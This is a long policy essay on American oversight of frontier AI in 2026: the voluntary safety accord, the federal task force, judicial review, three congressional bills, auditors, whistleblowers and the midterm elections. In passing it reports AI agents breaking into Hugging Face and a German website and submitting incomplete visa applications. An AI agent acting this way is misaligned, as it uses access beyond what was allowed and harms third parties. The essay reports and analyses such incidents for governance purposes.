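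Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that the signatories promised. A developer should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive both sets of reports and make sure the problems get fixed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the companies "have to self-police" and that the accord was "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time".

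NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. An auditor whom a company picks, pays and can replace risks siding with it, much as Enkidu, created to restrain Gilgamesh, became his friend. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord gives the public no way to read the report. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the president unserious about the risks.

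CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump announced the Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it and also supervises the agencies that use Section 702. The Force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the Force's charter makes industry the main manager of AI risks. Sacks takes part as an outside member. The charter allows for an extension, or for an agency to take over the work.

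Clayton's remarks sound firmer than the charter. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he compares the government's role to that of a police officer on patrol and says companies are responsible for what their agents do. In a recent example, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. The task force was considering making companies report such incidents.

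The six companies agreed to deadlines later, when they met the Force on 3 December. They are to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and each aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also reports that the companies themselves will hire the auditors. The accord is still voluntary, but a company that misses one of these dates will now do so publicly.

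### Whom the answers would limit

State governments had been writing binding rules while Washington relied on promises. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a wave of state laws that require safety plans and reports of serious incidents, as well as safety audits in Illinois. In October, California created a process for validating AI auditors, which addresses the question the accord left open.

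The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump set up a task force to challenge them in court and made some federal funding conditional on states not having "onerous" ones, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains. The Justice Department also joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, siding with a company that the federal government was supposed to oversee. A bipartisan draft bill in early June would have temporarily suspended certain state laws.

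House Democrats asked for reports of AI incidents within 48 hours, but as the minority party they could not compel anyone to supply them. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the danger. Four days later, California sued OpenAI. The state claims that a July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Other plaintiffs have made roughly the opposite complaint, filing antitrust suits that accuse AI companies of agreeing to slow the pace of development.

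The table groups the main responses by whom they would limit and shows how many weeks each came after the event it answered or followed.

| Date | Answer | Who made it | Whom it would limit | Weeks since the earlier event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Public objection to the Fable 5 order | Company | Federal government | 0 |
| 23 June | Legion's suit over the same order | Customer | Federal government | 1.6 |
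| 17 July | Report on the White House's choice of partners | Press | Federal government | 3.1, since the GPT-5.6 request |
| 29 September | Accord | Companies, with the president | Companies, if they keep their word | 9 to 13, since the July break-in |
| 12 November | Nonprofits' suit | Campaign groups | Companies | 6.3, since the accord |
| 16 November | Suit against OpenAI | State of California | Company | 15 to 20, since the July break-in |
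| 3 December | Dates for audits and board reviews | Companies, with the federal task force | Companies, if they keep their word | 9.3, since the accord |

Only the first three answers would restrain the federal government, and all three came within about five weeks of the June order. Anthropic and Legion had lost access to a product or to customers. CNBC's reporters had no such stake, and their story did the most to inform people outside the industry. The main answers after July all concerned the companies. The agents' break-ins probably explain much of this change, since people who learn that an AI agent has hacked a stranger's computer are more likely to want a stronger regulator than a more restrained one.

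The federal government moved faster. It went from the executive order to the order against Anthropic in 1.4 weeks, granted the first exemption in two weeks, and went from the accord to the task force in less than a week. Society responded almost as quickly in June, but its responses needed more time to have any effect. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days and the limits on GPT-5.6 about two weeks. Hardly any court, committee or legislature can finish its work in that time, so a check that starts after a restriction has begun will usually come too late for that restriction. It can only affect the next one, and only if somebody obtains a ruling or a law after the immediate problem has gone away. Legion, for example, had no commercial reason to go on at that point.

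Companies reached the president in May, before he signed the order, and the window shrank from 90 days to 30. The public had no text to comment on at that point, and ordinary citizens do not usually have that kind of access to the president.

### Is this a Red Queen effect?

Public fear of AI seems to have pushed a reluctant administration into taking on new tasks. In June the president boasted of removing burdens on AI companies, but by October he had appointed a task force that was considering mandatory incident reports. State laws are another sign of this pressure, since they give governors and attorneys general new powers. In Athens, too, citizens wanted the state to do more.

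The other half of the Athenian pattern is mostly missing in the United States. When Athenian officials took on new tasks, citizens gained new ways of controlling them, such as the council chosen by lot and the yearly vote on banishment. In 2026 no American outside the federal executive gained a lasting power over how it tests, restricts or shares AI models, and nobody outside government gained a right to see an evaluation or appeal a restriction. The June order's partner lists, its classified benchmark and Commerce's reading of export law all remained in place in December without a court ruling on them. So far the state seems to have grown somewhat stronger in response to the public's fears, without the public gaining more control over it.

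The federal structure of the United States may be grounds for some optimism. California can sue an AI company without Washington's approval, and the White House does not control the reports that companies file in Sacramento. If the state laws survive, outsiders could compare what companies tell different governments, which would be a real check on a federal agency that wants to hide something. But this would be a check by governments on each other, and it would help the public only if the states publish what they receive and state officials do not form their own comfortable relationships with companies that employ many of their voters.

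The state also showed some restraint in 2026. Officials withdrew the Fable 5 controls in less than three weeks and lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 sooner. The accord creates no new legal duties. Someone who worries mainly about weak governments could reasonably conclude that the federal state lost power to the companies after June. The opposite reading also fits the facts, because officials gained discretion over individual companies but no general law that applies to all of them.

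### Companies as a third side

Acemoglu and Robinson's model has only two sides, state and society, so an AI company that does not control the state has to count as part of society. This produces odd results. When California sues OpenAI over the break-in, a victory for California would count as a loss for society, although many Californians would see it as protection. When Anthropic resists the Commerce Department, its strength counts as the public's, although the company itself decides who gets Mythos when the government does not.

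Companies can also change sides. In the earlier numerical example, suppose that society and the state both start at 0.5, but that 0.3 of society's strength is the money, lawyers and technical knowledge of AI companies. As long as the companies resist officials, both sides climb to 1. If they side with the officials instead, perhaps in return for a say over the list of trusted partners, society drops to 0.2 and the state rises to 0.8. The gap is now 0.6, so the value of extra capacity, h, falls from 1 to about 0.35. Society's initial rate of change is then 0.35 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.05. Its capacity decays to zero, and the state settles at 0.63, as in the earlier despotic case. The switch doesn't require a legislature to vote for any new power, and it widens the gap by 0.6 because it takes 0.3 from society and adds it to the state.

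This inference from the model assumes that a company's strength transfers completely to one side, which does not happen with real companies. Within one year Anthropic sued the Pentagon, complied with the Commerce Department, criticised it in public, accepted its conditions and signed the accord. The Justice Department supported xAI in court. Each company wants fewer limits on itself, and may be content with limits on rivals. A better model would give companies a capacity of their own and let them contest the state and the rest of society separately. It would have to allow for the state protecting people from companies and for companies exposing abuses by the state. Nobody in this debate has worked out such a model, and with three sides it would probably have more than three stable outcomes.

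Foreign competition also gives companies leverage, which the two-sided model leaves out. On the day of CNBC's report in July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented its Kimi K3 model and said it performed close to the level of Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks called this worrying and warned that the United States could lose its lead if it slowed its own innovation. Officials who fear losing to China have a reason to give way to American developers, whatever the American public wants. The same fear can lead them to take control of a model, as they did with the June order, when they think China might use it.

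### What 2027 could show

If the companies name the auditors by 31 December and publish at least a summary of their findings, the accord will have given outsiders information they lacked. The names alone would be of little use. The Force's report, due on 1 February, matters more because it may recommend mandatory incident reporting. If it does, the important detail will be whether incident reports go only to the intelligence director's office or also to Congress and, after a delay, to the public.

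Escalation in the Red Queen's sense would mean that officials and outsiders both gain. For example, the new Congress could pass a law creating a power to block models, with published reasons and a right of appeal. The Commerce Department could replace private letters with a public rule. Mayer Brown notes that an existing category for new technologies would let the department publish the technical threshold it is concerned about. A ruling on whether remote use of a model is an export would also count, even if the government won, because companies and citizens would know what the law is.

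Capture would be less visible. Companies would choose lenient auditors, the Force would leave the main work to industry, and a federal law would replace the stricter state laws with little more than the accord. The strongest sign would be a restriction on a company in dispute with the administration but not on a friendlier company whose model can do the same things. Outsiders would need to test both models to notice, so independent access to models matters here too. Settlements of the California and nonprofit suits would be weaker evidence, since companies settle for many reasons.

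Stalemate is the most likely outcome for at least the first half of 2027. The state laws and the suits against companies could remain in court that long, and the Force can extend its own deadline. A presidential veto could block a strict federal law. Officials would keep asking developers to hold back models for a few weeks, developers would keep agreeing, and each restriction would end before anyone could challenge it. The first developer to refuse would change this, because officials would have to drop the matter or defend their power before a judge.

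## Can courts, legislatures and outside testers check an AI regulator?

If a developer refused to hold back a model and the dispute reached a court, the judge would want to know which rules officials had applied, but few people outside the government and the AI companies know them. Officials reportedly finished the American framework for voluntary reviews in early August 2026 and declined to make it public. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the president has taken control over model releases without clear authority from Congress. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party and hostile to this administration, but it concedes that the June action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

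### The unpublished framework

The June executive order settles only the 30-day limit and the NSA director's final say on which models it covers. For the rest, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a test. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out what makes a model subject to review, how long the review can last, who gets early access, how to contest a decision, and what the public will learn.

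The threshold for coverage is classified, so a developer cannot predict during training whether officials will want to review the model. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that some technical detail should stay secret, but notes that export rules have long published thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI, publishing a threshold that tells developers whether to expect a review. She doubts that a threshold based on computing power alone would work well, because later training can make a model much more capable without pushing it over the threshold.

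Outsiders do not know when the 30 days begin, whether officials can extend them, or what happens when they run out. The criteria for early access are also secret, although De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but exclude the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that they have done so, but the Democrats might not find out if they did.

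Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's article, published a follow-up in October on the legal website Lawfare. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that it is unknown who has access to the framework itself and whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for Britain's AI Security Institute, which did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 after the White House asked developers to let American testers go first.

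The order creates no appeal process. De Mooy wants developers to receive the decision and the reasons for it in writing, with narrow redactions for national security, and to be able to appeal to a different authority.

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, officials must explain themselves to a forum that can question them and impose consequences. So far they have mostly explained the framework to the developers they bargain with. Several senators have written to ask for information about it, but officials don't have to answer a senator's letter. Even a full answer would be hard to judge without a published standard, and there is no known penalty if officials take 60 days instead of 30. The framework may contain firm deadlines and a fair procedure for complaints. If it does, the government would lose little by publishing those parts.

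### What a judge can review

American courts normally review an agency's decision only once it is final and has legal consequences, which a request does not have. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, it issued no order that a judge could strike down. Requests from the president also fall outside the main statute people use to challenge federal decisions, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under it.

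Judges have sometimes examined whether a request that officials call voluntary is really coercive. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unfit for young people, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It had no power to ban books, but in 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that its notices amounted to censorship. In 2024 the Court allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group. An AI developer could rely on these cases, but it would have to accuse officials of coercion while needing their goodwill for its next release.

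Customers have a harder time challenging government pressure in court. In 2024, the Supreme Court threw out a suit by people who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their social media posts, because they had not shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them further harm. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have faced the same problem, since both the White House and OpenAI could say that OpenAI had made the decision.

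A formal order does not always help a challenger. In June the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act, and Congress exempted decisions under that act from the ordinary statute on judicial review. A challenger must therefore argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, and cannot win just by showing that they reasoned badly. This is probably why Legion LegalTech argued that the department had exceeded its powers.

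Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March 2026 to challenge the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. It needed two because officials had used two statutes, and Congress sends challenges under one of them straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that Anthropic would probably prove that officials were punishing it for its public criticism. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. It accepted that the company would probably suffer some harm, but gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during a conflict. Anthropic could keep working with civilian agencies but not as a Pentagon contractor. In August, according to the Center for American Progress, the administration was still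 defending the designation in court.

Judge Lin ruled 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days. So a court can act almost fast enough to affect controls that short, but only if the company sues at once and has a written decision to challenge. Anthropic did not sue over Fable 5. The two rulings also suggest that the outcome depends heavily on whether judges see the government's action as punishment for speech or as a military judgment about suppliers, and officials have a strong incentive to describe it as a military judgment.

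### Constitutional limits on licensing

No clause of the Constitution forbids Congress from licensing AI models, and Mark and Scher expect approval rules to survive a free-speech challenge. The stricter limits apply to how officials run a licensing system.

In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's procedure for approving films, ruling that a censor must quickly either issue a licence or go to court to justify the ban. In 1988 it held that a city could not give its mayor unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper racks, because nobody could tell whether he was refusing a paper for its opinions. The Court has since required fewer safeguards for rules that have nothing to do with content, such as permit requirements for large gatherings in parks. A limit on a model's hacking ability might count as such a rule, but a demand that a model avoid "woke" answers would not.

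The nearest case about software concerned Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. In 1999 an appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one, because officials could delay publication indefinitely and without clear criteria. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding precedent. Its reasoning would apply fairly well to an unpublished framework with no known deadline, if courts come to treat the release of a model as speech.

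Companies also have a right to due process. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. On that reasoning, a letter that shuts off a model without giving specifics is open to legal challenge. The Constitution can also make openness harder, because the Supreme Court has recognised that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets it promised to keep confidential. A law that requires officials to publish test results should therefore specify from the start which results they will publish.

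Judges may still defer to officials on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States, largely because Congress had written the law and had evidence for it. A statute would also strengthen the federal government's position on AI, so officials have a self-interested reason to want one.

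### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators rarely have time to follow what agencies do, but the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that they still oversee them. In "police patrol" oversight, a committee looks for problems by sampling an agency's decisions, holding hearings and reading reports. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to find out about decisions and complain about them, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols use up time on decisions that bother nobody, while complaints let legislators help aggrieved voters and take credit for it.

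By McCubbins and Schwartz's account, Congress oversees agencies mostly by responding to complaints. Secrecy disables this kind of oversight, which only works if the person harmed knows about the harm and dares to complain. Anthropic complained in June, but an organisation left off an unpublished list may not know whether officials rejected it or never considered it. If a complaint does reach Congress, members cannot easily tell whether officials broke their own rules.

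The remaining check is monitoring by members of Congress who can see classified material, but they cannot tell voters what they find. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned colleagues that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He could not disclose the interpretation, and Congress renewed the power anyway. The public learned of it two years later from Edward Snowden.

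Routine congressional oversight of AI will increase in 2027, when Democrats take over the committees and their subpoena power. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. An early test will come before the handover, on 17 December, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears before the Senate Banking Committee after a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales. It is less clear whether one committee will follow AI closely. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming chairs are lobbying against a select panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Dividing the work among competing committees may not be a bad arrangement, since the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had no such rivals and became a champion of the agency it supervised.

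### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for a federal law on frontier models. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee testing, the government could block dangerous models, and stronger state laws would remain in force.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
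| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How officials block a model | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Refusal of the approval each model needs before release | Commerce Secretary stops the release, or issues an emergency order |
| Federal safety standard | None that binds | Conditions for approval | Set by the government |

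The FRONTIER Act gives officials the least power and sets the most detailed rules for using it. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the version that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A provisional order would require a preliminary finding and lapse after 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and lapse after 90 days, so the Secretary could restrict a model for up to 135 days before needing a fresh finding to renew the order.

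Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would bear the burden of proof, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive each order, along with a report twice a year. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and large ones would publish their safety frameworks and redacted audits. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and to sue over violations. That last provision may be the most useful for accountability, because an attorney general of the other party would see much of what the Commerce Department sees.

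The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to the June order, but an official could avoid it by citing a different reason. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic partly relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the model, and the department could probably use that reason again. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review "regardless of the authority used", which would cover restrictions justified on other grounds.

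Other parts of the July bill are weaker. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the new regulator without a Senate vote. The regulator could raise the computing threshold that decides which models count, currently 10²⁶ operations, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. That keeps officials from extending their own reach, but they could miss a dangerous model trained below the threshold. The summary also lists no expiry date for the Act itself.

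The July bill would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers. The advocacy group ARI objected that the ban would start immediately and never expire, while the private verifiers meant to replace state oversight would take years to set up. Under Trahan's revision of 19 November, federal rules would displace only weaker state ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which notes that the full text had not yet been released on 29 November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the revision.

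Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a true licensing system. Hashim and colleagues describe it as in effect formalising what the administration already does. That would improve accountability even if officials made the same decisions, because developers could cite a statute in court. But delay would hurt the company, since a model stays off the market under a licensing law if officials do nothing, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it stays on sale. The 1965 film ruling dealt with this danger, and a deadline with a right to go to court would matter more in MONITOR than in either of the other bills.

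Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, measuring strength by power over companies. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grow. The legislation outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) would include incident reporting, civil penalties and due process for developers, with federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. The sponsors were still taking advice on the text in November, so the due process could range from a full hearing to a standard letter.

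Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues object that this is too slow for the technology. During those 18 months, officials could also stop a model before the standards and evaluators that might justify their decision were in place. The sponsors could fix this problem by making the appeal procedure start on the same day as the emergency power.

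All three proposals lapse when the current Congress ends in early January and would then have to be reintroduced. Passing one will be difficult because President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need about four Republican senators to end debate, and about 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

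### Government testers and private verifiers

The value of a rule that models must pass a test before release depends on the quality of the tester. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for such a system, notes that CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are only about five frontier labs to cover. Supporters of private verifiers answer that technology moves faster than law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verifiers, wants them to compete in a market and be accountable for real-world outcomes, according to Capitol Releases.

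Competition can also reward leniency if the company being checked chooses the checker. The best evidence comes from Gujarat in India, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of an experiment there in 2013. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59 percent actually did. The researchers chose half of the plants at random, assigned their auditors by lottery, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants then cut their pollution.

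Finding out what an AI model can do is much harder than measuring dust in a chimney, so a bad audit of a model would be harder to catch by rechecking. That makes the choice of auditor more important. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the largest developers would hire their own verifiers, as they will under the White House accord. But the bill would require verifiers to hold a federal licence, and congressional auditors to report every year on the verifiers' independence. Assigning verifiers by lot from the licensed pool would be a small change to the bill.

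The best argument for private verifiers is that they could also check the regulator. If the Commerce Department banned a model in which a verifier with full access had found nothing unusual, a judge or congressional committee would have evidence that came from neither the company nor the officials. A government tester who answers to the Commerce Secretary could hardly provide such independent evidence. But the FRONTIER regulator also licenses the verifiers, and a firm that contradicted the Secretary might fear losing its licence. A sensible law would let licensed verifiers give their findings to Congress and would let only a court revoke their licences. It could also keep some government testers, since private firms may lack access to classified information about weapons.

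### Whistleblowers in companies and agencies

Incident reports depend on someone at the company deciding to file them. In September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI executives had known for weeks that the company's agents had broken into a German website, and had kept it quiet. The following month OpenAI fired three employees. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that one of them believed the reason was putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI may have had other reasons, and a protected reporting channel with an independent investigator is one way to find out.

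The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act included protections for employees who report problems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The summary of the July bill has no section on such protections, although Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill. A Utah legislator plans to revive a proposal to protect AI company employees, according to Keith's (2026) *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

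All these proposals concern people who report on companies. An official who learns that her agency blocked a model to punish its developer has much less protection. A 1989 law protects most federal employees who report abuse of authority, including CAISI's testers, but not if they make classified information public. The law also excludes the NSA, which runs the classified test for frontier models. NSA staff can take a complaint to the intelligence committees or to an inspector general, a watchdog inside the government. De Mooy also relies on inspectors general, whom officials would have to notify if they failed to publish reports on their reviews. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed about 17 in one night in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

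The NSA has a bad record with whistleblowers. In 2002 several former employees complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about waste in an NSA data-gathering programme, and Thomas Drake, a senior official, helped the inquiry. The FBI later raided their homes. In 2010 prosecutors charged Drake, who had also talked to a reporter, under the Espionage Act. They dropped those charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence. Snowden has cited Drake's treatment as a reason for going to journalists instead of using official channels.

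### The provisions that would change most

Requiring a written finding for every restriction, whatever legal power officials use, would have mattered most in June 2026, because the Commerce Department would have had to tell Anthropic what the danger was. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, officials worried about a cyber weapon would have had to show that Fable 5 gave help the public could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's main argument was that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and a hearing officer could have tested that claim.

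De Mooy wants a model's release to go ahead by default when its review runs out of time, unless officials invoke a specific law. This would not have changed much for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released within the 30 days. It would have helped in the spring, when the White House stopped Anthropic from giving an earlier Mythos model to more companies and set no date for lifting the restriction. The waiting companies would have known when officials had to justify the restriction.

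Published criteria for early access, with reasons for each refusal, would have helped the firms that spent July trying to find out how to join the White House's list. A refused bank that could show it met the criteria would have had grounds to complain, and its senator could have asked the White House to explain the refusal.

Appointing testers independently would have mattered at Boeing, where the employees who knew that a test pilot had reacted too slowly to the faulty software were certifying the aircraft for the government while on Boeing's payroll. There is a chance to appoint AI testers independently soon, as the six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December to hire their auditors.

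Government testers also need the legal right to publish their results after a short delay for repairs, and to tell Congress if a superior stops them. In June, officials restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. A published finding on whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals would have given the public some evidence of why officials acted.

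## Can voting and public deliberation steer AI oversight?

Judges, committees and auditors check an AI regulator on the public's behalf. Citizens can also act for themselves, and how well they do depends on whether they are trying to remove officials who govern badly, set the goals officials pursue, or supervise how officials use a particular power. In ancient Athens, citizens did these three jobs through the yearly vote on banishment, the assembly and the council chosen by lot, respectively.

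### AI in the 2026 midterms

American voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) calls AI a newly prominent issue, since candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But the officials who had restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 kept their jobs. The president was not up for election, and voters do not choose the Commerce Secretary or the director of the NSA.

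In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, about four in ten said they were voting to oppose Trump, and most wanted Congress to check the presidency more (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). But they also overwhelmingly disapproved of how Congress was doing its job.

Pollsters got very different answers about how much AI mattered, depending on what they asked. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects the October polls by the New York Times and Reuters. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Cato Institute, 2026) cites the Gallup ranking, and *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) gives the exit poll figures.

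| Poll | What voters had to do | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Name the issue that mattered most to their vote | Under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Pick the country's most important problem | 3% |
| Gallup | Rank 11 issues | 10th |
| NBC exit poll | Rate its weight in their vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
| NBC exit poll | Say whether they would oppose a new data centre in their community | 76% would |

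The most quoted figure was the 56 percent who called AI a crucial or major factor. It is less impressive than it looks because voters could call any number of issues crucial, and about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, according to CBS News (2026). The question's wording is also uncertain. Nazzaro and Frazin report the answers as being about data centres alone, while Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports them as being about AI and data centres together. Voters angry about their electricity bills and voters afraid of superintelligence would probably have given the same answer.

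Campaigns thought AI and data centres were a winning issue. Hashim and his co-authors found in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messaging for almost half of the key battleground races, and that technology ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50 percent to 45.1 (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had already stopped issuing new permits for data centres, but he still lost to a Democrat who wanted a moratorium. Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and South Carolina that year, so it is hard to say how much data centres contributed to the wins in Ohio and Texas. Hashim and his co-authors conclude that AI does not seem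 to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

That seems right, and it limits what the new Congress can infer from the result. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, and they mostly voted Republican anyway. Each voter had one vote to cover the economy, the war with Iran, immigration and everything else. Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, but none of the questions in the table covered whether officials should be able to block a model, or who should check them if they do.

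### The data centre measures

Ballot measures put a single question to voters, so they are better than elections at setting goals. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and voters favoured new limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the local government approved large industrial projects. Other trackers count between 38 and 50 measures, partly because some include votes held earlier or later in 2026.

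Most of the 40 measures were narrower than the headlines about a national rejection suggested. KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026) reports that at least twelve places restricted the size of data centres and six banned data centres entirely. Trenton, Ohio, banned those drawing more than 25 megawatts. Hubbard, also in Ohio, banned all data centres, including conversions of existing buildings, with 77 percent in favour. According to National Law Review, critics questioned whether the 25-megawatt limit has a technical basis, because it is hard to measure and rests on old data on facility size.

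Citizens started more than half of the measures, and technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group's estimate in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). So the higher spending did not win the vote, at least on a question about voters' own neighbourhoods. But Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, count only 265,967 votes on local measures, around a quarter of 1 percent of a normal midterm turnout, with 77 percent for restriction. These voters also lived in places where opponents had organised well enough to get a question on the ballot, although the 77 percent is almost identical to the 76 percent in the national exit poll.

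The measures may not stop much construction soon, because state law often protects projects that already have approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 earlier local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027.

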